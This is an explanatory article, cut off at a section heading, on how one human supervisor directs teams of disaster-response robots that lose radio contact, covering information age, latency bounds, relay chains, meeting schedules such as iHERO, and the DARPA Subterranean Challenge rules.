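# Human supervision of disaster-response robot teams when updates arrive late

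## The base station, the robots and the loss of contact

In human supervision of disaster-response robot teams, one person is in charge of several robots that search, map or work in places too dangerous for rescuers, such as collapsed buildings, flooded districts, mines and burnt-out industrial plants. This supervisor works from a base station, a fixed or slowly moving post outside the danger zone, and sets the robots' tasks, checks their reports and steps in when needed. Rescue robots first drew wide attention in 2001, when responders used them at the collapsed World Trade Center. Since then responders have mostly used one robot at a time, with a person steering it by camera. Researchers who work on teams want one person to direct four or more robots, but the supervisor often cannot communicate with robots that have gone some distance into the damaged area.

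### Four robots and three beacons

Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues (2019) describe such a mission in *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*. The disaster area covers several square kilometres and has a few widely spaced radio beacons. A robot can exchange messages with its supervisor only when it is close to a beacon.

In this example mission, an earthquake has damaged a district two kilometres by three. The base station stands at the southern edge, three beacons each cover a small circle of ground, and four ground robots, R1 to R4, search the district. At nine in the morning the supervisor sends R1 to a group of collapsed apartment blocks in the north, R2 to a school, R3 to a row of warehouses and R4 along the river. Each robot carries an instruction set, which is the tasks and conditions it follows while out of contact. Within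 a few minutes all four have driven out of range.

For an hour the supervisor hears nothing. At 10:00, R2 returns to a beacon and sends its map, pictures of two spots where someone may be lying, and a report that at 9:40 it passed R1, which had tipped over beside a wall. That report is already twenty minutes old, and R1 is still out of contact. R3 has orders to meet R1 at 10:30 and swap data, so it will drive to the meeting place and wait even though R1 is not coming. Al-Hussaini and colleagues use a similar case to motivate their work: with four robots in the field, R1 fails, the supervisor does not foresee the consequences, and the mission suffers badly.

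Ordering the robots to report more often helps, but it leaves them less time to search. If a robot is working 900 metres from the nearest beacon and drives at half a metre per second, its return event, the trip back into range to deliver data and collect orders, takes half an hour. Getting back to where it was takes another half hour. Each exchange of messages therefore requires an hour of driving, and probably more, since the robot may not be able to drive in a straight line.

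### Why the link fails

A robot is out of contact when it cannot exchange any message with the supervisor, directly or through another device. Distance alone can cause this, and walls make it much worse. In a recent case at a German chemical plant, a damaged reactor was found to contain a highly explosive, shock-sensitive gas after a fire in November 2024. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Field*, describe how a task force sent in a ground robot to open a valve and let inert gas flow into the reactor.

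People had to stay about 200 metres away. The team could not set up a Wi-Fi link over that distance in the time it had, partly because nobody could enter the building, and brick walls reinforced with steel severely weakened the signal. Only the robot manufacturer's own low-bandwidth radio could cover the range, and it needed two repeaters, which receive a signal and resend it, on nearby roofs. The fire brigade also tried to fly a drone inside to give the robot's drivers a second view, but broke off the flight because too little signal got through the structure. This operation involved one building and had a plant crew on hand to help, while the example mission has to cover a whole district.

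Underground, rock obstructs radio links as walls do in buildings. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made this part of its Subterranean Challenge, or SubT Challenge, a robot search competition that ended in 2021. DARPA's *Competition Rules* (2021) attribute unreliable links below ground to limited line of sight, difficult radio propagation and varying geology. A single bend in a tunnel can put solid rock between a robot and the base station.

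Responders also cannot count on the phone and data networks they would use on an ordinary day. Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck Venezuela within minutes of each other on June 24, 2026, and severely disrupted power and communications in major cities, including Caracas, according to the Search Dog Foundation's *Six SDF-Trained Search Teams Deploy in Aftermath of Venezuela Earthquakes* (2026). DARPA had barred teams from using the internet or cloud computing during SubT runs, reasoning that neither is dependable after a natural disaster.

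Engineers can extend radio coverage. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team, which won the SubT final, used walking robots that set down small radio modules as they went, and a roving platform on a cable that served as a communication hub. Robots can also carry each other's data. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which robots exchange data in the field, so that one robot driving back to the base station can deliver another's findings along with its own. These measures help a great deal, but a robot that keeps exploring will eventually pass the last radio module, and data carried back by another robot still arrives late.

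### Why a person stays in charge

Researchers and responders give several reasons for keeping a person in charge even when robots can work alone for an hour. Some of those reasons have weakened more than others over time.

People know things about the disaster that the robots do not. In the mission of Al-Hussaini and colleagues, first responders use their expertise and protocols to mark areas of interest, either at the start or as news comes in. A responder may know, for instance, that the school was full when the earthquake struck. Choosing where the robots start also depends on human expertise, as well as on coordination with other rescue teams and a situation that keeps changing, according to *Optimizing Start Locations in Ergodic Search for Disaster Response* (2025).

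Risk is the more important reason. Turning the valve at the chemical plant might have detonated residue in the reactor. The robot might also have set off an explosion by knocking against something, and parts of the upper floor might have given way beneath it. The task force knew these risks and went ahead. Al-Hussaini and colleagues see human supervision as a way to let the decision-maker's own attitude to risk determine which robot does what, and they consider it mandatory where lives depend on the outcome. Their argument rests on responsibility, so better robots do not weaken it.

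*Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups about searches for missing people, held with eight police officers from five departments in Virginia. Its review of earlier work lists legal responsibility, and the need for plans that an agency can explain and audit, among the barriers that have kept multi-robot systems out of urban search. The sample is small, and looking for a lost person in a town is calmer work than searching rubble, but an incident commander after an earthquake also has to answer for the plan.

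The third reason, that people must confirm what the robots find, looks weaker than it once did. In *Towards a General Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams* (2011), Petersen and von Stryk argued that people were far better than machines at interpreting images and that this would not change soon, so they wanted the supervisor to confirm or discard each suspected victim. Ten years later this was still sensible practice in the SubT Challenge. Robinson and colleagues report that their team had to accept many false alarms from its object detectors to miss little, so the supervisor checked every detection before submitting it.

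DARPA has since moved to the opposite rule. On every course of its Triage Challenge, which uses drones and ground robots, software must locate casualties, assess their health and sort them by urgency without any human help. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) forbid team members even to confirm or reject a category that the system proposes. The rule sets a target and does not prove that machines meet it. DARPA also plans for medics to examine the urgent casualties by hand, so people would still check the patients, though not on a screen. Still, it is no longer obvious that a supervisor has to look at every picture, although somebody still has to decide which building comes first and how much danger is acceptable.

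### Grades of control

Losing contact does more or less harm depending on how the supervisor controls the robots. Robinson and colleagues describe a system with four levels of control: teleoperation, waypoints, directed autonomy and full autonomy.

In **teleoperation**, a person drives a robot remotely. The driver steers by watching camera pictures, which requires a working link in both directions. Petersen and von Stryk point out that teleoperation interfaces need real-time video and map data, high bandwidth and one person for each robot. Driving becomes slow and tiring well before the link fails. The drivers at the chemical plant had three camera views, little light and a low-bandwidth radio link, and they took about ten minutes to reach a nearby reactor whose position they already knew.

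With **waypoints**, the person picks a point on the map and the robot finds its own way there. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think this would have been particularly useful at the plant. Their robot could not do it on the day because the add-on box holding the necessary sensors and software relied on Wi-Fi and had no protection against corrosive air or water. Waypoint control needs contact only while the supervisor is setting the point. A robot that loses the link on the way can still reach that point, but then has nothing to do. A longer list of points lets it continue for longer, unless something blocks the route to one of them.

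**Directed autonomy** means that the robots choose their own actions while the supervisor steers them with tasks and priority areas. In the system that Robinson and colleagues describe, which Team CSIRO Data61 built for the SubT Challenge, the robots bid for tasks, and the robot best placed and equipped for each task takes it. The supervisor can also assign a task directly, or draw a region on the map and raise the priority of either the region or every path that crosses it. Prioritizing paths works well when nobody knows yet how far a space extends.

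Petersen and von Stryk propose a general way to build such influence into a team, which is to change the costs that go into the robots' method of dividing up work and leave the method itself alone. Suppose cost is simply distance, and R2 is 250 metres from a park and 400 metres from the school. R2 will choose the park. If the supervisor halves the cost of everything around the school, the school's cost falls to 200 and R2 goes there, without anyone driving it or telling it which street to take.

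This grade still works in part when contact is lost. A robot keeps choosing tasks by the last priorities it received, and it can still share data with any robot it meets. However, the supervisor cannot redirect robots that are out of contact. If the supervisor moves the priority area at ten o'clock because of what R2 has brought back, R2 gets the change because it is at the beacon, while R3 and R4 continue with the earlier priorities.

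Under **full autonomy** the robots operate without human input throughout, so losing contact does not change how they behave. But findings that never reach the base station are useless, so even highly autonomous robots have to return periodically. Team CSIRO Data61 made this a separate task, in which a robot drove towards the base until it had uploaded all its data and downloaded whatever was waiting for it.

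Robots at any of these grades can also differ in how they get permission to act. Petersen and von Stryk distinguish decisions that a robot carries out unless the supervisor vetoes them within a set time from decisions that wait until the supervisor confirms them. When the robot is out of contact, no veto can arrive, so the first arrangement amounts to full autonomy, while the second leaves the robot standing still. The emergency stop also depends on contact. DARPA required every SubT team to be able to halt its robots by radio, but only those within effective communication range.

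### The SubT Challenge as a test

DARPA designed the SubT Challenge around these conditions. The published rules and the teams' own papers make it the best-documented test of one person supervising a robot team through unreliable links. It lasted three years and cost $82 million, according to Tranzatto and colleagues. Teams competed in a tunnel event in 2019 and an urban underground event in 2020, and DARPA cancelled a planned cave event because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The final, held in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky, combined all three kinds of terrain.

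Each team could have five people in the staging area outside the course, but only one of them, the supervisor, could use the base station, see maps and findings, or send the robots commands by radio. The other four, the pit crew, launched and repaired robots and changed batteries. They could talk freely with the supervisor but could see only data such as battery levels and network status. Nobody from the team could enter the course, so if a robot got stuck inside, only another robot or the supervisor could free it. DARPA did not ban teleoperation, but told teams not to expect it to be viable and to plan for high-level commands at most.

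The final had two preliminary runs of 30 minutes and a deciding run of 60 minutes. In the deciding run, teams looked for 40 objects of ten types, including mannequins standing in for survivors, mobile phones, backpacks and pockets of gas. A report earned one point if it named the right type of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position, measured in a straight line. A report 4 metres too far east and 4 metres too far north would be about 5.7 metres out and earn nothing, even though the robot had found the object.

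DARPA also capped reports at 25 for the 20 objects in each preliminary run and at 45 for the 40 objects in the deciding run. Wrong reports counted against the cap, as did repeat reports of an object that had already scored. In the deciding run, a team could therefore make five wrong or repeat reports and still score every object, or 25 if it found only half of them. The cap mattered most to teams that found many objects or whose detectors raised many false alarms. It was one reason supervisors spent part of their hour checking pictures.

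A report counted from when it reached DARPA's command post, regardless of when the robot made the discovery. If a robot found a survivor while out of contact in minute 45 and came back into range in minute 61, the team scored nothing. Teams therefore had to weigh further exploration against returning to range in time to report, as R2 does in the example mission.

A separate virtual competition had no supervisor. Teams submitted software that had to search on its own in a simulation that included a model of underground radio propagation. The main competition is closer to the example mission, but it differs in important ways. Its hour-long run is short, since a robot in a large disaster area might be gone for several hours. Its robots could also drop radio modules along the way, and the pit crew could service any robot that returned to the start.

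The Triage Challenge is newer than SubT but tests supervision at a distance less directly. DARPA planned the final for November 2026, with runs of 5 to 30 minutes on mainly outdoor courses and five or six staff per team. Its listed challenges do not include severe communication limits, which had their own heading among SubT's difficulties. DARPA does discourage human steering on autonomous runs, by counting any time a supervisor spends within four feet of the base station's tables as teleoperation.

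### One driver, one robot

Robot use in recent disasters looks very different from the example mission. After the Venezuelan earthquakes, a team from Carnegie Mellon University took snake robots, long jointed machines with a camera at the front, into collapsed buildings in La Guaira. One team member drove the robot while rescue workers and civilians watched the pictures, according to the university's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela*. The driver used a video game controller and software coordinated the joints, the French technology site Clubic reported in *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants* (2026). A cable connected the robot to its control box, which largely prevents loss of contact within the cable's length, but in the one search that Clubic describes in detail the robot got only four to six metres into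 the rubble. The team found no survivors in its three days on site, though it could help rule out some places where people might have been.

The same laboratory had gone to Mexico City after the 2017 earthquake. Its members told IEEE Spectrum, in *What CMU's Snake Robot Team Learned While Searching for Mexican Earthquake Survivors*, that they used their robot once in three days with a Red Cross crew.

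Researchers usually ask how many robots one person can handle, but at the German chemical plant the single ground robot had more than one operator. A member of the plant's crisis team stood by to tell the operators which reactor and valve they were looking at, and firefighters flew the drones separately.

No single supervisor directed several autonomous robots in any of these three cases, let alone robots that were out of contact. Three cases are a small sample, but Zhou and colleagues also write that ground-robot fleets are not yet widely used in urban search, and that researchers have tested robotic search systems mainly in controlled or simulated settings. Most of the evidence on how one person supervises four unseen robots therefore comes from simulations, competitions and staged field trials.

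## How old the supervisor's information is, and how to limit its age

At 10:00 in the example mission, the supervisor has a full report from R2 and a second-hand sighting of R1. Information age is the time since the supervisor's newest information about a robot was known to be true. Suppose all four robots drove out of range at 9:05. R2 is now at a beacon, so its information age is zero. R2 passed R1 at 9:40, so R1's information age is 20 minutes. The supervisor has heard nothing about R3 or R4 since 9:05, so theirs is 55 minutes.

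The team's information age is the age of its oldest item, 55 minutes. The average over the four robots is only 32.5 minutes, and it would drop each time R2 returned to the beacon, even if R4 had fallen into the river.

Network engineers use the same measure. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) defines age as the current time minus the time stamp, not the arrival time, of the freshest update received.

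Between updates, the age of the supervisor's information rises by one minute every minute. Each delivery cuts it to the age of the data that just arrived, so a graph of age against time has a sawtooth shape. If R2 returns exactly once an hour and reports its current state, the age of its data averages 30 minutes and peaks at 60. If another robot delivers R2's data each hour after a twenty-minute drive, the average is 50 minutes and the peak 80. Irregular returns also raise the age. If R2 delivers its own reports at alternating intervals of 30 and 90 minutes, it still returns once an hour on average, but the age averages 37.5 minutes and peaks at 90.

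A latency bound is a limit that the supervisor sets on how old the information about any robot may become. With a bound of one hour, anything a robot finds at 9:25 must reach the base station by 10:25, whichever robot carries it.

### Slow signals and thin links

Old information is easy to confuse with signal delay, the time a message takes to cross a working link. Delay matters most in teleoperation, where a fraction of a second is enough to do harm. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten volunteers steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick while software delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. The longer the delay, the more slowly they drove and the further they strayed from the route. For both speed and accuracy, the first step to make a statistically significant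 difference was from 200 to 300 milliseconds.

The volunteers' brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Speed did not fall significantly between 400 and 500 milliseconds, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that drivers have no more compensating to do by then. With ten people, the test could easily have missed a further drop.

A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 15 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, which is enough to clip a door frame but doesn't affect a supervisor's choice between a school and a park. Twenty minutes without news greatly affects that choice, even if every message arrives instantly once the robot is back in range.

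Low bandwidth is a third problem, and it can make information old even when the link never breaks. Suppose R2 takes four pictures a minute and its radio can send only one. If it sends them in the order it took them, then after an hour the supervisor is looking at a picture from minute 15, which is 45 minutes old. If it always sends the newest one, the supervisor's picture is never more than a couple of minutes old, though after an hour about 180 pictures remain on the robot. Yates and colleagues point out that keeping updates timely is different from using a link fully and from minimizing the delay of each message. A source that sends as fast as it can may fill the queue with stale updates, and sending less often can then make the receiver's information fresher.

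### How far a robot may have gone

A robot can have travelled at most its speed multiplied by the age of the supervisor's information about its position. At half a metre per second, that is 600 metres after twenty minutes and 1,650 metres after 55 minutes. The area in which the robot might be grows with the square of the age. A circle with a radius of 600 metres covers about 1.1 square kilometres, and one with a radius of 1,650 metres covers about 8.6, which is more than the district's six square kilometres. By ten o'clock, the supervisor can no longer use speed alone to narrow down where R3 and R4 are.

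Other knowledge narrows down where the robots could be. R4 has orders to follow the river, R3 is supposed to be among the warehouses, and neither can drive through walls. R1 had tipped over when R2 saw it and can't drive on its side, so its twenty-minute-old position is probably as good as a new one. Because age matters more for some information than for other information, Yates and colleagues also discuss penalties that do not rise linearly with age. The error in an old estimate levels off if the system settles down by itself and grows exponentially if the system is unstable.

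Robots can make the same kind of estimate about one another. In *Epistemic Prediction and Planning with Implicit Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams* (2023), each robot keeps four possible tracks for every unseen teammate, to allow for different combinations of failures. It also keeps four tracks for itself, representing where its teammates might think it is, so that all of them can head for the same rendezvous without exchanging a message. These estimates go wrong when something happens that no track covers. In *Robust Online Epistemic Replanning of Multi-Robot Missions* (2024), a robot therefore revises its estimate when it finds that a teammate is not where it expected, and passes the correction to any robots within range.

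### Silence as evidence

A supervisor can also learn from not hearing from a robot, if they expected to hear from it. Suppose robots fail on 10% of legs, where a leg is one outing between two scheduled contacts. A failed robot never arrives, and rubble or detours make 20% of working robots more than ten minutes late. In 100 legs, 10 robots fail and 18 of the 90 working robots are more than ten minutes late. Of these 28 late robots, 10 (about 36%) have failed.

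This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(failed, given late) = P(failed) ÷ [P(failed) + P(late, given working) × P(working)]

If only 5% of working robots are more than twenty minutes late, the denominator becomes 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.145, and the probability of failure rises to 69%. A supervisor who assumes a robot has failed when it is ten minutes late will therefore be wrong about two times in three, falling to about one time in three if the supervisor waits twenty minutes.

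These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If robots fail on only 2% of legs, the chance that a late robot has failed is 9% when it is ten minutes late and 29% when it is twenty minutes late. If bad ground makes half of all working robots ten minutes late, the chance at ten minutes is only 18%, even with the original failure rate. A supervisor needs to know how punctual the robots are on this kind of ground, but early in a mission there may be few legs to judge by.

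The calculation also treats each robot separately, which is a mistake when one cause can stop several from reporting. Suppose all four robots should have reported at the same beacon, and there is a 2% chance that the beacon has lost power. If only one robot is ten minutes late, a beacon failure is an unlikely explanation. If all four are, the probability that the beacon is down rises from 2% to about 77%, because four independent delays, each with a 28% chance, would occur together only about 0.6% of the time.

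A supervisor can also use a robot's silence to judge where it is unlikely to be. Suppose the supervisor's best guess is a 30% chance that R3 has come within range of the second beacon, 50% that it is among the warehouses and 20% that it has gone beyond them. A working robot in range gets a message through nine times out of ten. If no message arrives, the chance that R3 is near the beacon falls to about 4%, and the chance that it is among the warehouses rises to 68%. DYALab's *Robot Networks*, a page by a research group at the Colorado School of Mines, describes a method of this type, in which robots use a disconnected teammate's silence to refine their estimate of its location and plan a rendezvous. Schack (2024), in *Can you hear me now?*, a thesis from the same institution, reports that methods which plan or predict such meetings got partial maps back to the base station sooner. In the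 best case, they did 87% better than earlier methods on a score that rewards early delivery.

### Keeping contact or planning to meet

To keep the supervisor's information from getting too old, robots can either stay connected to the base station all the time or leave and come back on a schedule.

To stay connected, robots can form a relay chain, in which each robot stands within radio range of the next and passes messages along. The supervisor then hears from the farthest robot almost at once, and can watch its live video or drive it. However, every robot in the middle has to stand still. Six robots with a range of 3.5 metres can form a chain that extends 21 metres, but only one of them can explore new areas.

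Dropping radios as relays frees those robots to move forward. *Communication-Restricted Exploration for Small Teams* describes a team that uses signal strength to guide how it spreads out and calls up more robots when it needs to go beyond radio range. When no spare robot is left, the one nearest the entrance drops a small beacon in its place and moves to the front. Team CERBERUS did something similar in the SubT Challenge. The number of radios the robots can carry limits this approach. R2 is working 900 metres from the nearest beacon, so if each radio bridged 50 metres of rubble, connecting R2 alone would take 17 radios.

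Schack explains that requiring the team to stay connected ensures that everything it finds reaches the base station, but keeps robots from getting to some places. Letting robots disconnect opens up those places, but someone has to work out when and where they will meet again. Schack shows that planning under communication limits is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems of that kind.

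A team can also explore out of contact and form a chain to the supervisor only when a robot needs a person, for instance to drive it through a tight passage or confirm what it has found. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. In a simulated cave, eight robots mapped the whole place and handled five such requests in 1,571 seconds. Switching from exploration to a chain and back took about 131 seconds per request on average, but far less when robots went straight from one chain to the next. When the software prevented these direct changes, the mission took 2,792 seconds. The supervisor could also walk towards the robot to shorten the chain. When the supervisor stood still, the team handled only three of the five requests because it had too few robots to reach the other two.

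### The ring of meetings

The best-described scheme for guaranteeing a latency bound without continuous contact comes from a group at Peking University. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *iHERO*, start with all robots next to the supervisor and arrange them in a ring, so that R1 has meetings with R2, R2 with R3, R3 with R4 and R4 with R1. When two neighbours meet, they go through the same steps each time:

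1. They merge their maps and compare time stamps.
2. They find the frontiers, meaning the edges between explored and unexplored ground, and share out those that no other robot has taken.
3. They check whether one of them has to go back to the supervisor before they meet again.
4. They fix the time and place of their next meeting.
5. They separate, and explore until then.

Data from any robot reaches every other robot after at most as many meetings as there are robots. A single returning robot can therefore bring the supervisor news of the whole team and take back new orders to pass around the ring. Robots that meet by chance swap data but don't schedule another meeting, because extra appointments would break up the ring.

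The scheme relies on two lists of time stamps that each robot carries, with one entry per robot. The first shows how recent the robot's own data about each teammate is. The second shows how recent the supervisor's data about each teammate will be after the returns already scheduled. The deadline for the next robot's return is the oldest time stamp in the second list plus the latency bound.

Tian and colleagues prove that the bound holds if every return event happens before the deadline set by the previous one and makes the supervisor's oldest entry newer. The first condition works because the supervisor's information is always oldest just before a robot arrives. The second prevents a robot from repeatedly bringing fresh news about itself while the entry for R4 never changes.

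Suppose the four robots are working closer together than in the example mission, with a latency bound of one hour. The supervisor's oldest item dates from 9:20, so a robot has to be back at the beacon by 10:20. R2 and R3 meet at 9:50. R3 is already due to meet R4 at 9:55, R4 to meet R1 at 10:00, and R1 to meet R2 at 10:05. After these meetings, R2 and R3 could meet again at 10:12 at the earliest, at a spot 15 minutes from the beacon. A robot returning from there would arrive at 10:27, seven minutes too late, so one of the two must go back to the beacon before they meet again.

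In a ring, iHERO always sends the earlier robot of the pair, here R2. R2 meets R1 at 10:05 as scheduled, then drives ten minutes to the beacon, arriving at 10:15. It brings its own current state, R1's from 10:05, R4's from 10:00 and R3's from 9:55. The oldest entry is now from 9:55, and the next deadline is 10:55.

The two robots then plan what to explore before they next meet. The software starts with a route through all the frontiers they could visit and checks whether a robot could still get from the meeting place to the supervisor in time. If not, it removes a frontier and tries again. Unless the supervisor has set a priority area, it removes the frontier that would take longest to reach and then get back to the supervisor from, so a tight bound removes the distant frontiers first.

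*MoRoCo* (Tian, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extends the scheme to several supervisors, each with a team, and lets robots leave the ring for a job such as a relay chain and rejoin it later. In the March 2026 version, whichever of the two robots can reach the supervisor sooner after its last appointment goes back. However, the published test calls for a return only if even the faster robot would miss the deadline, when it is already too late. The iHERO test warns in time because it checks whether the pair can still meet and return afterwards.

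Sending one robot on behalf of the rest saves a lot of driving. Tian and colleagues compared the ring with three other arrangements, using four simulated robots, a 150-second bound and a stationary supervisor. They ran each arrangement three times in each place. The percentages are the share of the area covered by the supervisor's final map.

| Place | Each robot returns by itself | Same robot always returns | Separate subgroups | Ring |
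|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 67.9 | 86.4 | 74.7 | 91.5 |
| Small office | 70.6 | 71.1 | 84.7 | 77.3 |
| Large office | 63.6 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 69.5 |

Robots that returned by themselves made 16 trips per run, compared with about five for the ring. Subgroups covered more than the ring in the small office, which fits the paper's concession that the best meeting pattern depends on the layout and is hard to choose in advance.

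Other methods drop fixed appointments. In *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026), robots estimate, within an agreed window of time, how much effort it would take to get in touch, and do so only if it would take little. This cut exploration time by up to 23%. In *OpenSpace Lab Solution to the IROS 2026 Indoor Exploration Competition* (2026), a robot that has built up enough unreported map can hand it to a connected teammate nearer the base station and go straight back to exploring. Each robot also reserves enough time to get home at the end. *BodyGuards* (2026) applies the ring's meetings and return events to robots that escort people through unknown places.

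FlyKites also uses a ring but gives a weaker guarantee. Zhang and colleagues require only that some robot return within a set interval of the latest visit by any robot. If the interval is one hour and R2 visits at 10:00, the next visit is due by 11:00, however old the news about R4 is. In practice, meetings around the ring keep that news fairly fresh, but the rule doesn't limit its age.

### When a robot misses a meeting

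A failed robot leaves a gap in the ring, which stops updates from getting through. In both iHERO and MoRoCo, a robot goes to the agreed place, waits for a set period and, if its partner has not arrived, treats it as failed.

How the ring is repaired depends on which neighbour notices the breakdown first. If R3 breaks down before it meets R2, R2 waits, then drives to the place where R3 was due to meet R4. R2 knows the time and place because that appointment has already been passed round the ring. R2 meets R4 there, which closes the ring without R3. If R3 breaks down after meeting R2 but before meeting R4, R4 notices first. R4 does not know where R2 will be, so it picks a new meeting place and sends word the long way round the ring. R4 also has to wait longer than R2 would before giving up, because R2 might still be on its way.

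Tian and colleagues set the two waits at 20 and 40 seconds and disabled two of six simulated robots in a cave. Robot 3 failed at 110 seconds, and its neighbour detected the failure at 172 seconds, after waiting 20 seconds at the meeting place. Robot 5 failed at 263 seconds and its neighbour detected this at 305 seconds, but the ring was not restored until 398 seconds. The four remaining robots finished the map at 624 seconds. The information age can slightly exceed the bound while a robot waits, so the guarantee holds only if nothing fails. In the MoRoCo tests, with waits of 30 and 60 seconds, the neighbours of two failed robots also detected the failures in time, and the teams finished exploring.

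Choosing how long to wait for a late robot means judging how likely it is to have failed, and by the earlier calculation the right wait depends on how punctual working robots are. A wait of twenty seconds, long enough to drive ten metres at iHERO's top speed, may work in an office, but a robot climbing over rubble could easily lose that much time on one obstacle. Every missing robot in these tests had failed, so the tests don't show how often the rule would mistake a late robot for a failed one.

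### How far the robots can reach

A latency bound limits how far from the supervisor the robots can go. A single robot with speed v and radio range r loses contact at distance r. Whatever it sees just after that must reach the supervisor within the latency bound T, so the robot must be back in range by then. It can spend half of T driving out and half driving back, so it can go as far as r + vT/2 from the supervisor. At 0.5 metres per second, with a range of 3.5 metres and a bound of 120 seconds, that is 3.5 + 30 = 33.5 metres.

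For N robots and a supervisor who stays put, Tian and colleagues give this limit, without a proof:

distance ≤ (1 − 1/2^N) × T × v + N × r

One schedule that reaches the limit shows where the halving comes from. The robots start in a line along a straight, empty corridor, spaced one radio range apart, with the nearest one range from the supervisor. They all drive outwards together, keeping their spacing so that they stay in contact. At T/2, the first robot turns round with everyone's data, and it gets back to its starting place at T, just within the bound. The supervisor's information now dates from T/2, so the next delivery is due at 1½T. The second robot can therefore drive outwards until ¾T, because it only has to return to its own starting place, from which the first robot can relay its data to the supervisor. The third robot turns at ⅞T. Each extra robot halves the time left before T,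 and the last of the N robots also started N radio ranges from the supervisor.

With the same speed, bound and range as before, the limits in metres are:

| Robots | From driving | From radio range | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 3.5 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 7.0 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 10.5 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 56.3 | 14.0 | 70.3 |
| 6 | 59.1 | 21.0 | 80.1 |

Going from one robot to two adds 18.5 metres, but going from four to six adds only about 10. The driving part never exceeds 60 metres, however many robots there are, because a robot moving at half a metre per second cannot carry information further than that in 120 seconds.

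The formula gives an upper limit, and real teams will fall well short of it. The schedule above assumes a straight corridor where no robot looks into a side room, slows down for an obstacle or waits for a partner. The last robot turns round as soon as it reaches the far end, and does so only once. The formula also covers only where a robot can be, and a laser scanner reaches somewhat further, up to 8 metres in the iHERO simulations.

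### What fresher news costs

Tian and colleagues ran six robots with these speeds and ranges through a simulated office of 50 by 30 metres, with the supervisor in one corner. The far corner is 58 metres away in a straight line, well inside the 80-metre limit. But under the 120-second bound, the supervisor's map covered only 53% of the office. Long, separate corridors made the routes much longer than the straight line, and the robots also had to spend time meeting.

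In the first run, the robots' later visits to the supervisor added little to the map. They returned at 87, 173, 207, 275, 361 and 431 seconds, and added 15, 19, 0, 6, 2 and 4% of the office. By the third visit they were spending most of their time on travelling and meetings. In the second run, with a bound of 240 seconds, the supervisor got a map of the whole office in four visits, which added 45, 15, 15 and 18%. In both runs the visits add up to about 7% less than the total, and the difference is presumably the area around the starting point. The oldest information reached 118 seconds in the first run and 227 in the second, so both bounds held. But in the second run the supervisor had to wait 232 seconds for the first update, and the others came at 432, 588 and 762 seconds.

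The same arithmetic applies to the example mission, where R2's round trip to the nearest beacon takes an hour. If each robot reports for itself under a two-hour bound, a robot working that far out spends half its time driving. A one-hour bound leaves no time for searching. With a ring, one robot's trip can serve all four. Under the two-hour bound, if that robot arrives with news up to thirty minutes old, the next delivery is due ninety minutes later. The team therefore spends one of every six robot-hours driving to the beacon and back, or about 17%, plus detours to the meetings, which may be long in a district of six square kilometres.

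The longest possible bound is not always best for exploration either. *PRoID* (2026), which studies robots that must choose between exploring and reporting to a fixed base station, points out that leaving all reports to the end gives the most time for exploring. But robots that report along the way get an up-to-date map of what the others have done, and waste less time covering the same ground. In a MoRoCo simulation, Tian and colleagues varied how often two teams had to exchange data. The teams explored 72% of the area twice with a bound of 240 seconds, 41% with 300 and 45% with 360.

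The supervisor can also change the bound during a mission. In the large office, one supervisor tightened it from 160 to 120 seconds, later loosened it to 250, and had the complete map after 860 seconds. A tight bound makes sense early on, when the robots are close by and each visit brings a lot of new information. It can be loosened later, when the unexplored ground is far away. If there are signs of survivors, the supervisor may instead want to tighten the bound as the mission goes on.

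Moving the base station works better than either. iHERO lets the supervisor move to any explored spot, as long as the drive to each agreed meeting place takes no longer than before. In a cave with five robots and a bound of 100 seconds, the team mapped 59% of the area when the supervisor stayed in place and all of it when the supervisor moved three times. The MoRoCo tests show the same on a larger scale. With four robots, a 160-second bound and a supervisor who could not intervene, the ring covered 76% of a building, about 80% of a cave and 33% of an indoor area of 120 by 90 metres. Older exploration methods, to which Tian and colleagues had added return trips, covered less in every case. When the supervisor could move and steer the team, the ring covered all three completely.

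Trials with real robots have been small. Tian and colleagues sent four small ground robots through an office area of 25 by 20 metres, with a limit of 120 seconds on the age of the supervisor's information. The information was never more than 102 seconds old, and the supervisor, a robotics expert, had the full map after 484 seconds. In the MoRoCo trial, two supervisors with two robots each mapped an office of 100 by 30 metres in about 2,500 seconds. The limit was 300 seconds, and the maximum age was 287 seconds for one supervisor and 263 for the other.

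In both trials the supervisors walked into the area that the robots had just mapped. This is safe in an office, but after an earthquake the ground between the base station and the robots may be too dangerous to enter. A supervisor who has to stay outside is limited to the range of a fixed base station, and can extend it only by adding robots or radios, or by accepting older information.

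## Orders written in advance

Under a latency bound of one or two hours, a robot may go that long without hearing from the supervisor, and a single command rarely keeps it working that long. If the supervisor only tells R3 to search the warehouses, R3 will stop when it finishes or when fallen masonry blocks the way, and stay there. Without contact, the supervisor can't deal with problems as they come up, so they have to decide before R3 leaves what it should do if rubble blocks a road, if it comes across a broken-down robot, or if its battery drains too fast.

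Three things that may or may not happen on an outing can combine in eight ways, and ten can combine in 1,024, which is too many to plan for separately. An instruction set stays short because it links a few tasks by conditions, and many combinations lead to the same task, such as driving back to the beacon.

### The seven tasks

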